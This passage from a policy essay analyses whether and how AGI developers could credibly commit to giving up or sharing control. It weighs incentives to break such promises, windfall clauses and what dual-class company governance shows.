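The delay would have to be short. In the doubling example, the developer would give up control in year 4, when the gain is 16. Three more months would raise the gain to about 19, still below the cost of 20. Six more months would raise it to 22.6, giving a developer that would have kept the original promise a reason to break the extended one. The developer should not be able to declare the emergency itself, since it could create one by delaying safety work.

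The new controllers may also be worse than the old ones. Seven founders who worry about AI risk might be safer than one president who wants to stay in office. MacAskill himself lists concentration and abuse of power among the main drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated private companies.

A developer could give up sole control of AGI without transferring that control to another group. The developer and an outside body could both have to agree before anyone used AGI for certain purposes, such as military ones. They might sometimes fail to agree, so the rules would have to specify a safe default, probably that nobody uses the system for that purpose. Requiring both to agree protects against a bad outside body, but it would not help if that body conspired with the developer.

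If one developer hands control to a cautious board and its competitors do not, a competitor that has promised nothing may take the lead. Investors may also prefer such competitors. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company bound by the clause could pay in shares and offer new investors a prior claim on its profits. They add that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it cannot avoid distorting investment.

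A developer could make its promise conditional on its main rivals signing too, although a single refusal could then release everyone. Forethought's treaty would go further by banning members from training the most advanced models outside the project and cutting off AI-related trade with countries that defy the limits. That would bind many more rivals, but the resulting monopoly would be worth much more to anyone who seized it. The gain from breaking the promise would therefore start higher in the break-even calculation, and the kill switches and other safeguards would have to be stronger from the start.

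The objection about rivals is weaker against sharing control than against stopping work, because changing who elects the board does not take away a developer's chips or researchers. It may slow decisions, though, which matters if competitors are only weeks behind.

Waiting also makes commitments harder to secure, because developers are most willing to promise while they do not know who will succeed. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a company with a clear prospect of enormous profits would find the Windfall Clause more expensive and be less likely to sign it.

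### Where the company evidence stops applying

The record of dual-class companies is most useful for the years before AGI, when developers still depend on investors and obey courts. Lawyers drafting a promise to share power today can guard against the methods founders have used to keep control.

Evidence from ordinary companies is a much weaker guide to what a developer would do once it had AGI. Founders who keep control of an ordinary company gain limited money and influence, and the state remains far stronger than they are. The 17 fixed-date clauses that Kim and Michaely followed worked well partly because no founder could ignore a conversion that the law treated as complete.

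Delays could also matter more with an AGI developer. Sunset clauses usually run for years, and shareholders can wait months for a judge's ruling, as Meta's are doing now. But if the gain from controlling AGI doubled every year, it would grow by about 40% during a six-month wait, and the developer might be much harder to restrain by the time of the ruling.

Employees may also lose the influence that OpenAI's staff had in 2023, because a developer whose AI systems did most of the research could let its staff leave. Protests and refusals to cooperate have stopped some presidents from holding on to power, but they would be less effective if AI could replace the police and officials that presidents rely on.
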